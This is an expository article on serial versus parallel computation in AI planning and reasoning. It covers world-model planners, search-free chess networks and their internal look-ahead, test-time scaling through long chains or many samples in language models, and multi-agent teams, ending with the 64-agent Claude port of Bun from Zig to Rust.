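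In their test, prediction time fell from 19.7 to 4.1 seconds on the same GPU. Total planning time fell only from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds, because encoding images, scoring plans and other overhead took 12 to 14 seconds in both versions. Average success over four simulated tasks rose from 85.8% to 90.5%, so skipping the intermediate predictions evidently didn't reduce success. It also kept errors in those predictions from building up.

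*Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also predicts only the state at the end of a complete plan. Replacing this with step-by-step prediction raised the time to score the plans from 2.3 to 11.2 milliseconds and left the success rate almost unchanged (96.1%, against 96.3%). Suppose the method compares 300 five-step plans in each of ten rounds. Step-by-step scoring then needs about 15,000 predictions, and the longest chain that must run one after another is 55. Predicting only the end state needs about 3,000 predictions, and the longest chain is 20 network runs, including those that build a starting plan.

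That starting plan is still computed serially, with a second network proposing each action and the world model predicting its result before the next action is proposed. Removing this plan cut the success rate from 96.3% to 68.2%, while removing the parallel search that follows it cut the rate only to 93.8%. The short serial calculation therefore contributed more than thousands of parallel comparisons, at least with a search this small, though part of its benefit came from what the second network had learned.

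Fast-JEPA's complete planner takes 10.9 milliseconds, compared with 730 for LeWorldModel and 390 for Gao and Xu's version on the same type of GPU. This difference matters when the environment changes during planning. In a version of the tasks with moving targets and doorways, LeWorldModel's average success fell from 82% to under 2%, while Fast-JEPA's fell from 96.5% to 74%. These planners differ in more than speed, but when Zhang and colleagues imposed equal delays of up to 0.8 seconds on every planner, success on two of the four tasks also dropped sharply.

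These results are consistent with the theory that a network with a fixed number of layers can't reproduce every possible chain of events, because these plans are short, the simulated worlds are simple, and an approximate endpoint is enough to rank the plans.

### Larger actions and shorter horizons

A planner can also take bigger steps. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) uses a planner that repeats each action five times, so five predictions cover 25 steps. In the example of 1,000 plans, this would cut the chain from 50 predictions to ten and the minimum time from half a second to a tenth of a second. However, the plan can't change course partway through a repeated action.

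Plans can be coarse at one level and detailed at another. *VJEPA* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI researcher Yann LeCun for world models that predict at several timescales. A planner using such a model could divide 100 steps into ten subgoals and then work out the ten steps to the first one, making 20 predictions in a row instead of 100. It would still have to refine the plans at each level, and the hierarchical planner tested in *WARP-JEPA* (2026) does this in 30 to 90 successive iterations.

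Finding good subgoals is a separate problem. V-JEPA 2 could move objects to a new place while planning one step at a time because the researchers supplied two intermediate images, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. In effect, the researchers had made the coarse plan themselves. RoboJEPA received only an image of the final state, and its largest model succeeded in 27% of such tasks. V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% with a cup and 50% with a box, although the two sets of tests also differed in other ways.

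A value estimate can stand in for the later steps of a plan, just as a chess program scores a position without playing on to checkmate. With a perfect estimate, looking one step ahead would be enough. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) trains a model so that the distance between two states approximates how hard it is to get from one to the other. Its planner still used 2,000 samples and looked 64 to 100 steps ahead, so the estimate guided a long search rather than replacing it. By the decision theorem, for any parallel method of estimating values, there is also some version of the circuit game in which following the estimates earns less than any chosen fraction of the best reward.

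### Computing all the time steps together

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* mentions a wasteful way to avoid simulating step by step. A computer could guess the whole sequence of states and check every step at the same time, since each check needs only two neighbouring states. But the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. Parallel-in-time methods make this idea practical by using the errors they find to improve the guess.

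These methods rely on linear steps being easy to combine. If each step halves a number *x* and adds 3, one step gives 0.5*x* + 3, two give 0.25*x* + 4.5, and four give 0.0625*x* + 5.625. Processors working in parallel can merge neighboring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so reduce 1,024 steps to one formula in ten rounds. For a nonlinear system, the methods start with a guess of the whole trajectory, replace each step with a linear approximation near the guess, solve the linear version by merging, and repeat from the improved trajectory.

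The number of repetitions depends on how predictable the system is, as Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*. They measure predictability by the largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences between two starting states grow or shrink. If differences shrink, the method can compute *T* steps in time proportional to at most (log *T*)². *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) explains that the logarithm is squared because, when differences shrink steadily, about log *T* repetitions are enough and each one takes about log *T* rounds of merging.

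Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would take about 400 rounds, and 1,024 steps would take 100. But 50 steps would still take about 32 rounds, and the extra work in each round could easily cancel that gain. The method therefore suits long, detailed simulations much better than the short plans of current robots. It also needs a lot of computing resources when states are large. V-JEPA 2 describes each image with about 360,000 numbers, so an exact linear approximation of one step would need a table of 130 billion entries.

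The method loses its advantage in systems where small differences grow. Planners that sample whole action sequences also have trouble with some of these systems. *The Trajectory Bundle Method* (2025) reports that MPPI, one such planner, performs poorly on systems that are unstable without constant correction, such as a pole balanced on its end. A small difference in an early action can change everything that follows, so a plan that looks good in simulation may fail in the world. For such physical systems, frequent observation and quick correction are likely to help more than simulating the distant future faster.

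## Chess networks that choose moves without a tree search

Deep Blue, Stockfish, AlphaGo and the robot planners all search possible futures before choosing an action, but an AGI might not have to. A strong chess player often sees a good move at a glance, and a trained neural network can similarly pick a move in one pass, without a tree search. If an AGI chose most of its actions this way, how well tree search divides among processors would matter much less.

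A network is a stack of layers. The multiplications within a layer don't depend on one another, so a GPU can do them at the same time, but each layer needs the output of the one before. The number of layers therefore sets the span of a decision. A 15-layer network computes 15 layers in sequence whether the position is easy or hard. An MCTS program that ran the same network for 400 simulations in a row would compute 6,000 layers in sequence.

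### Learning from Stockfish's evaluations

The first strong evidence came from Google DeepMind, where Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate Stockfish. Their paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, was first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took the positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second judging each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning.

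The largest network was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of a move's value from the position and the move. To play, it estimates the value of every legal move and picks the highest. The estimates don't depend on each other, so a large enough GPU could compute them all in about the time one takes.

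The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost games while programs play on, people and programs rarely play each other and so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, partly because nobody has tested them in slow tournament games.

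Two of the network's failures came from judging each position in isolation. It did not receive the history of the game, so it could not tell when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning, because the training data scored every forced checkmate at 100%, however many moves it took, and the network could keep switching between winning plans without completing any. To fix this, when the network's top five moves all scored above 99%, the team checked this with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation matched, played Stockfish's choice among the five. The player that earned the 2895 rating therefore relied on search in some winning positions.

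### Stronger networks since 2024

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer designed around the geometry of the chessboard. It has 191 million parameters and 15 layers, and one pass gives a probability for every legal move. Playing the most probable move, it reached a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's largest network, and used about one fifty-sixth as much computation per decision. Most of the saving comes from running the network once per decision instead of once per legal move, as DeepMind's does.

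The same network can also estimate who is winning. Its rating rose to 2466 when it searched one move deep, evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the best move. This took about 20 times the computation but added almost nothing to the span, because all the evaluations can run at once.

### Looking ahead inside the network

A network could choose good moves by recognising patterns in the current position or by working through future moves inside its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that normally combines a network with MCTS. They used only its 15-layer network, without the search, on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's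 rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

Their first experiment used activation patching. Activations are the numbers that a network computes at each layer, and Leela keeps a separate set for each square of the board. The team ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original. If this changed the output, the network had been using information stored there. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move enough, on average, to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square had less than a third of this effect on the log odds.

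The second experiment looked at attention, the mechanism that moves information between squares. Out of about 1.5 million attention weights, the team set to zero only the one that carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small separate program that reads information from the network's activations. It identified the square the third move lands on with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

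*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found similar but weaker signs for the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh, which is the player's own fourth move, seems to be near the limit. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good lines of play. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it compares alternatives. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer Leela network works on different candidate moves along largely parallel pathways. A network may therefore do something like a small tree search in which the branches run in parallel.

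This evidence is limited because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, and they don't know exactly what algorithm the network uses. Cruz can't rule out that the algorithm is sophisticated pattern matching.

Look-ahead also doesn't guarantee that the network plays the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the last. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead, although the signs of look-ahead remained. Counteracting the network's bias toward safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

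In 97% of these puzzles, the network's estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. A GPU can evaluate both resulting positions at the same time, and comparing them would usually have revealed the mistake. Even a very shallow parallel search can therefore correct some of the errors the network makes in a single pass.

### Paying for search during training

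Andy Jones studied how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained AlphaZero-type programs, which learn by playing against themselves with MCTS. According to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses some of the data, the searches grew trees of 64 nodes during training, and Jones then varied the number of nodes during play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports that computation in training and in play can replace each other according to a simple relationship. A program with more training can match a less trained one while searching less.

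Jones had expected computation during play to be much less demanding than computation during training, and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. The paper's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

Chess ratings give a rough idea of how much search a better network can replace:

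| Network | One pass | One pass per legal move | 400 MCTS simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, as tested by Ruoss and colleagues | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Chessformer | 2374 | 2466 | not tested |

The first two rows come from Ruoss and colleagues and the third from Monroe and colleagues. Both teams set the rating of DeepMind's largest network at 2299, so the rows are roughly comparable. Search raised AlphaZero's rating by 693 points. Leela's network closed 515 points of that gap in a single pass, and Chessformer came within four points of AlphaZero's full search by looking one move ahead. Chessformer's evaluations can all run in parallel, unlike AlphaZero's 400 simulations, which depend on one another. However, Chessformer has about seven times as many parameters as AlphaZero's network and a better design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect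 of more training.

Moving work from play to training helps because much of it can then be easily split across processors. The Stockfish evaluations that Ruoss and colleagues used would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. Each evaluation is independent of the others, so 10,000 processors could finish them in about 21 hours.

Learning is less parallel. The network went through 10 million updates, each based on 4,096 examples, and each update starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. If an update took a tenth of a second, training would take more than 11 days, and extra processors would help only by shortening each update. But this delay occurs once, before the network plays its first game. An AGI that had to react within a second could benefit from a search that took months, if training had prepared it for that kind of decision. This is easy in chess because the rules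 never change. A planner in an unfamiliar situation might have to do more of the computation when it makes the decision.

### Why search still helps

The networks that play without search still get much of their strength from searches done before play. DeepMind's network learned from Stockfish's searches, and Chessformer learned from games in which Leela searched 600 nodes for each move. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), a study of Connect Four and Pentago, calculates training compute as a product of several factors, including the number of MCTS simulations per move. In such systems, increasing training compute largely means doing more search in advance.

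Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the released Leela version of Chessformer by having it play against itself without any search. Their best version gained only about 17 Elo, but the experiment was short, at 2,000 updates, so it doesn't show that learning without search must fail. DeepMind's network remained much weaker than Stockfish, the engine that produced its training data. In the tournament where the network was rated 2299, Stockfish was rated 2711 using the same 0.05 seconds per legal move that it had used to produce that data.

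Search still makes a trained network stronger. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports an Elo rating of 1,658 for a network that plays without search and 3,251 for the same network with 100,000 searches per move, which take an estimated five seconds or less on a desktop GPU. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 Elo. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that another chess model, ChessLFM, gains about 310 Elo from search but takes 759 milliseconds per move instead of 24.

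A better network does not make search redundant either. Monroe and colleagues replaced an older network in the full Leela engine with Chessformer and gave both versions the same search time. Chessformer added 112 Elo when the older version had time for about 160,000 simulations per game, and 105 when it had time for 640,000. If search could easily make up for a weaker network, this advantage should have shrunk much more.

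The remaining difficulty is the fixed number of layers. Miłosz and colleagues measured how often the released network solved puzzles with a forced checkmate. Solving one requires a correct move at every turn, and the network makes a fresh pass each time. After the right first move in a mate in five, it faces a mate in four. Dividing each success rate by the rate for the next shorter mate therefore gives a rough estimate of how often the first move is right:

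| Checkmate in | Puzzles solved | Estimated share with the right first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75% |

A single pass through the network is less reliable when the winning line is longer, though it still finds the first move of a mate in five about three times out of four. The network runs the same layers for every position, whereas a search can spend more time on the hard ones.

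Adding layers does not always help. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks of different depths with the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with eight layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. A network evidently needs enough parameters, data or better training to use extra depth. If inherently serial problems exist, no fixed number of layers will be enough for all of them.

### Planning inside and outside a language model

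Language models can get around the fixed number of layers by writing out intermediate steps. The network runs again for each token (a word or part of a word), and each run can use everything written so far. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) trains models to plan internally and externally, and tests them on board games. In internal planning, the model works through possible moves in its own text. In external planning, a separate search program explores the moves, guided by the model.

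An external search program and a model that plans within a single text use parallel hardware differently. Suppose a planner has to judge nine positions, and the model needs 20 tokens for each. The search program can run all nine judgements at once, in the time it takes to write 20 tokens. The model that plans internally has to write 180 tokens in a row, but it can use what it learned from the first position when it considers the second, and skip positions that no longer matter. Parallel alpha-beta search involves the same tradeoff between judging positions at once and using earlier results to skip later ones.

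## Language models: one long chain of reasoning, many samples or many agents

A language model can use more computation on a problem by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or by writing many chains at the same time and combining their answers. Only writing many chains can use a large number of processors. Researchers have compared the two methods using equal numbers of tokens, and single models with teams of models. The results depend mostly on the problem's structure.

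### Why a chain of reasoning is serial

A language model can't start on one token until it has finished the one before, because each run of the network needs all the tokens written so far. If a network has 60 layers and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it must compute 600,000 layers in sequence. But the model can process all the tokens of a question in parallel, because they are known in advance.

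Reasoning models use a lot of this serial computation. According to the survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), they can write thousands of tokens before they answer, breaking the problem into parts, trying different approaches and correcting mistakes.

### Many answers to the same question

A program can also ask the model the same question many times at once. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random. With enough hardware, generating a hundred answers takes about as long as generating the longest one, and the program then has to choose one of them.

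*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) describes three ways to choose among sampled answers. Suppose five samples give the answers 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, and a scoring program rates them 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1. Majority voting picks 12, the most common answer. Best-of-N picks 15, the answer with the highest single score. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and picks 12, which totals 1.1 against 0.9 for 15. Using scores can recover a right answer that few samples gave, but if the scorer is bad, it will pick a wrong answer that most samples avoided.

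Taking a majority vote across samples makes a model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a vote of three samples is correct 65% of the time and a vote of 101 is correct about 98% of the time. If the model is correct only 40% of the time, a vote of 101 is correct about 2% of the time.

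Rare successes need a different calculation. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is 63%. With 300 tries it is 95%. But the right answer will usually appear only once or twice among the hundred, so a vote would miss it. The extra tries help only if the program can check which answers are right, for example by running the code the model wrote.

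The formula also depends on using the right *p*. If a model solves 1% of a set of problems, a hundred tries would help a lot if it has a 1% chance on each problem, but extra tries would gain nothing if it always solves the same 1% and never solves the rest. Real problem sets mix the two cases, which is one reason for the diminishing returns from larger samples that *Seer Self-Consistency* (2025) mentions.

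Voting also requires answers that a program can count. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), a study of models that search the web, notes that open-ended answers vary too much to compare directly, so it also tests verifiers that check the answers. Verification works well when an answer is hard to find but easy to check.

### Using one choice to guide the next

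Suppose a problem requires ten choices in a row, each with four options, and only one sequence is right. There are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, so a program that guesses whole sequences at random needs about a million tries on average. If it can check each choice before making the next, it needs at most 40 checks.

A million processors could make the million guesses at once, but random guesses would have only a 63% chance of including the right sequence. Four processors could check the four options for each choice in parallel and finish in ten rounds.

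This advantage comes from the checks along the way, so a long chain of reasoning helps most when the model can detect an error partway through. With a lock that has ten four-way dials, working through the dials in order saves nothing, because the lock gives no sign of progress until every dial is right.

Tree search over partial answers combines the two methods. In each round, the model writes several possible next steps, a second model scores them, and the search continues from the best ones. As in Particle MCTS, the steps within a round run in parallel and the rounds run in order.

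A model could also decide for itself when to branch. Suppose it writes 1,000 tokens to set up a problem, opens four branches of 2,000 tokens each, and then writes 500 tokens to combine the results. The total is 9,500 tokens, but the longest chain is 3,500, so the answer could arrive 2.7 times as fast as from a single chain. If one branch needed 5,000 tokens and the others 1,000 each, the total would be the same, but the longest chain would be 6,500 and the speed-up about 1.5. Uneven branches are probably also why Deep Blue lost efficiency in tactical positions.

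### A problem that favours long chains

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studied a problem in which shortening a chain slightly can require an enormous number of extra chains. The model gets a list of links between numbered points. The links form two separate networks that look alike. It must work out which of two target points is in the same network as the starting point.

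Their first theorem shows that a single chain can solve the problem if its length may grow like a fixed power of the number of points. Chains of a fixed length can't, even if the number of chains grows like a fixed power and their answers are put to a majority vote. As the networks grow, the vote is no more accurate than a coin toss. This is because a model writing a few tokens is equivalent to a circuit with a small, fixed number of layers, and counting votes adds only a few more. The theorem assumes that such circuits can't solve every problem that an ordinary program can solve with very little memory, which most researchers in complexity theory believe but nobody has proved.

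The exponential gap in the paper's title comes from a simpler setting, where an explorer learns the network by asking for the neighbours of one point at a time. The network is a string of *d* junctions. Each junction connects to the next by a short path of *l* links and a long path of 2*l* links, and the explorer can't tell from the junction which is which. When *d* is large, an explorer that can ask slightly more than 2*ld* questions almost always succeeds. An explorer limited to somewhat less than 1.5*ld* questions hardly does better than chance, because to succeed it would have to guess right at unusually many junctions. For a majority vote of such explorers to be right two thirds of the time, the number of explorers has to grow exponentially with *d*. A single explorer could get the same result by asking about a third more questions than each of them.

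Mirtaheri and colleagues say that this setting is only a heuristic picture of how a language model reasons, so they also ran experiments. They trained small four-layer models on networks of this type, with dead ends added. Some models learned from examples of the shortest path to the target. Others learned from the full record of a depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then goes back to try another. On networks with a depth setting of five, the search-trained model always found a valid path, while the model trained on shortest paths never did.

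The shortest-path model was evidently guessing at each junction. Its measured success rates followed the chance of guessing the whole shortest path, which is 1/(3 × 4^(*d*−1)) at depth *d*, or one in 48 at depth three and one in 768 at depth five. At depth five, it would therefore take about 768 samples to have a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 2,300 to have a 95% chance. Mirtaheri and colleagues then ran the search-trained model many times in parallel with various limits on chain length. For any fixed total number of tokens, fewer and longer chains did better.

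Three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters behaved similarly on a small network of this type. They needed about a thousand tokens to do noticeably better than chance, partly because they first described their general approach. Extra samples hardly helped until the chains reached that length. The paper concludes that parallel sampling becomes the better use of tokens once the chains are long enough.

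Training can lengthen chains even when it isn't designed to. A third type of model had learned from examples that showed a path to the target but left out the failed attempts. Mirtaheri and colleagues had it solve new problems and trained it further on its own correct solutions. After four rounds, its success rate at depth three had risen from 21% to 92%. Its chains had also become longer, because the correct solutions often included backtracking from a wrong turn.

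Independent chains are a weak form of parallelism, though, and processors that share results can solve this problem quickly. Each point on a path gets its own processor, which first stores the points one step away on either side. In the next round, each processor reads what the processors for those points have stored, which gives it the points two steps away. The distance doubles every round, so ten rounds are enough to connect the ends of a path of 1,024 links. Parallel-in-time simulation merges steps in the same way. The theorem therefore shows the disadvantage of running short chains that can't communicate, but it is little evidence of what parallel hardware could do with a program that shares results after every round.

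### Comparisons at equal token budgets

Longer chains have also done better on ordinary mathematics problems, but by much smaller margins. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow instructions such as "Think for 1024 tokens". The model earned one point for a correct answer and lost 0.3 points for every 1,000 tokens by which it missed the requested length. Such training makes the comparison fairer, because simply cutting a chain short may interrupt a calculation that was going well.

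They then compared longer chains with majority voting at the same total number of tokens, and found voting "almost always worse". Voting still helped when tokens were plentiful, in some cases by more than 10%. Longer chains also had diminishing returns, since accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the length. Going from 512 tokens to 1,024 helped about as much as from 1,024 to 2,048.

One of the paper's examples shows an error that either method could fix. The model had to find the largest possible real part of an expression with complex numbers. When told to use 512 tokens, it reached the last step but added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600 instead of 291,600. When told to use 3,600 tokens, it added them correctly. A vote among several short chains would probably have corrected the error too, since other samples would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Voting is much less useful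 when every short chain runs out of space before an essential step.

The comparison covers one small model, mostly on competition mathematics, with chains of up to 3,600 tokens. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a larger model and longer chains in *s1*. They created s1-32B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. To make the model reason for longer, they stopped it from ending its reasoning and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two *r*'s in "raspberry", but after "Wait" it rechecked the word and counted three.

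This raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems. The score levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and adding the word too often could make the model repeat itself.

In another test, Muennighoff and colleagues took majority votes of up to 64 samples from the original Qwen model, and the votes still didn't match s1-32B. They conclude that serial reasoning works better than parallel sampling. The test can't support that conclusion because the two models were trained differently, and the result may only show that the training worked.

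A later test in the same paper used s1-32B for every method and got the opposite result. A tree search called REBASE, with 16 parallel paths and a second model scoring the steps, improved more with extra tokens than either majority voting or longer chains did. The token counts leave out the scoring model's work, so they understate the computation the tree search used. The long chains were also limited by how much text the model could handle. When the prompt allowed up to 512 steps, the model exceeded that limit on 12 of the 30 questions, and its score fell sharply. Running more paths in parallel can still add computation after a single chain has reached the limit.

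### When shorter chains do better

Long chains can also go wrong before they run out of space. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) sorted a reasoning model's answers to each AIME problem by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length and then fell.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several answers to the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, the shortest answer was right an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more often than a randomly chosen one, depending on the model. Across all the benchmarks, the longest answer was right 5.4 to 18.8 points less often than a random one.

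These findings don't show that cutting a chain short would improve it. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the same pattern when they kept only samples below a certain length. They suspect that in short chains the model tends to have been on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and attempts to repair them. A model that has made a mistake may need the extra tokens to recover.

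A program with parallel hardware can still use this pattern. It can start several chains at once, accept the first answer and stop the rest. The shortest chains in the comparison were 25% to 50% shorter than a random one, so this would cut the waiting time by the same proportion and make the answer more reliable. However, it requires more computation than running one chain. If an average chain has 10,000 tokens and the shortest of eight has 6,000, the program writes 48,000 tokens in total to save the time of writing 4,000.

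*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) uses the same pattern to improve voting. It divides the number of votes for each answer by the logarithm of the length of the solutions that reached it. Suppose five solutions of 8,000 tokens each give one answer and four solutions of 1,000 tokens each give another. With natural logarithms, the scores are 0.56 and 0.58, so the answer with four votes wins. With 16 samples per question on AIME problems, this method clearly beat ordinary majority voting, and it also beat always taking the shortest solution.

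Some tasks allow parallel sampling and step-by-step revision to be combined. *S* (2025) generates several programs in parallel, then uses test results to repair each one over several rounds. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, this scored 9.9% higher than a majority vote of 16 samples and 15.6% higher than two rounds of repair on a single sample. The three methods used different amounts of computing, so part of the lead may come from extra computing. Code suits this approach because a failed test rejects a bad answer and gives the model information for the next attempt.

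### Teams of agents

An agent here is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as web search and reacting to the results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of agents sharing a task. They used six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools, the instructions and the total computing budget the same, so each member of a team had a smaller budget than an agent working alone.

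They tested four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their outputs at the end. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, all the agents exchanged messages over several rounds of debate. A hybrid team had a coordinator and also let the agents talk to one another. The table gives average success rates for three of the five arrangements. The figures marked "about" follow from the percentage changes the paper reports.

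| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Office work | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

The centralised team did 81% better than one agent on financial analysis and 50% worse on crafting. Decentralised teams scored slightly higher than one agent in web research (34.7%) and office work (66.4%). Averaged over every kind of team and task, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%.

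The records of individual runs explain the two extremes. A single agent judging a merger searched the news, then company filings, and ran short of steps before it had looked at anything in depth. A team assigned regulatory news, filings and effects on the business to different agents, and the coordinator combined their findings. Crafting a diorite wall in the game takes three steps: look up the recipe, put the diorite in the grid and craft the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting agent had anything useful to do, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

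Kim and colleagues gave every set of tasks a complexity score between 0 and 1. Financial analysis got 0.41 and crafting got 0.42, so difficulty doesn't explain the contrast. The financial questions split into parts that an agent could study without knowing the other results, while in crafting each step changes which steps are possible next.

The paper also proposes a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table gives this only mixed support. On the office tasks, a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, yet decentralised teams did better. On the command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time, yet centralised teams did worse. The statistical model behind the rule explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A simpler version that uses only the language model's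 strength and the number of tools and agents explains 36%, so the measures of coordination add very little.

The experiment provides limited evidence about parallel hardware for three reasons. The teams had at most four agents. The program that joined the independent agents' outputs did not vote or compare them, so their low scores are not evidence against majority voting. And Kim and colleagues measured success for a fixed budget, not time. A team that used six times as many tokens but finished in half the time would do badly on this measure, although someone who needed a fast answer might prefer it.

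Larger teams could spend more of their effort communicating. Four agents form six pairs, while 64 form 2,016. If every agent reports only to a coordinator, 64 agents need 64 connections, but the coordinator has to read every report. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured the work done per token and found that it does not vary linearly with the number of agents. Coordination overhead grew with team size when communication had no set structure, and adding structure kept it down.

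### How 64 agents ported Bun

In May 2026, a much larger team of agents completed a task that Kim and colleagues' results on software might have suggested was unsuitable. Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from Zig, the programming language he originally wrote it in, into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that translating all 535,496 lines took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

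The preparation was mostly serial. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude recorded the decisions in a guide. A workflow then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and saved the results in a second file. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

The first full attempt failed within minutes. All the agents were working in one copy of the project, and they ran commands that hid or deleted one another's changes. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies, with 16 agents in each. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. At its peak, the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

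None of this code worked at first. Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 separate units so that it would compile faster, but some units depended on each other in circles. The agents had to fix this before the compiler could report about 16,000 further errors, which they could then work on in parallel. A workflow ran the compiler once for each unit, saved the list of errors and divided them up by file, so that the agents wouldn't get in one another's way by repeatedly running the compiler.

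The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Getting the program to run and pass its tests on six combinations of operating system and processor took most of the remaining time. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the first two days of automated testing, but the full set didn't pass on every system until about six days after testing began. Sharing a disk also delayed the agents, because a single slow search command could stop all reading and writing on it for minutes.

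The task divided well because the agents could take most decisions from the old program instead of discussing them. An agent translating one file could see exactly what the file had to do from the original, and how to write the result from the guide. The compiler and the tests then checked the work. Bun's tests, which contain about a million checks, are written in TypeScript, so they worked for both the old program and the new one. A team designing a new program would have had no original to copy and fewer tests, so its members would have needed to agree on much more before working separately.

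Sumner is not a neutral source, since he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an unreleased version of an Anthropic model. He reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had run on the Rust version since June. There is some outside evidence that the Rust version is in use, since Willison (2026) found that his own copy of Claude Code contained Bun 1.4.0, although the newest published release was 1.3.14.

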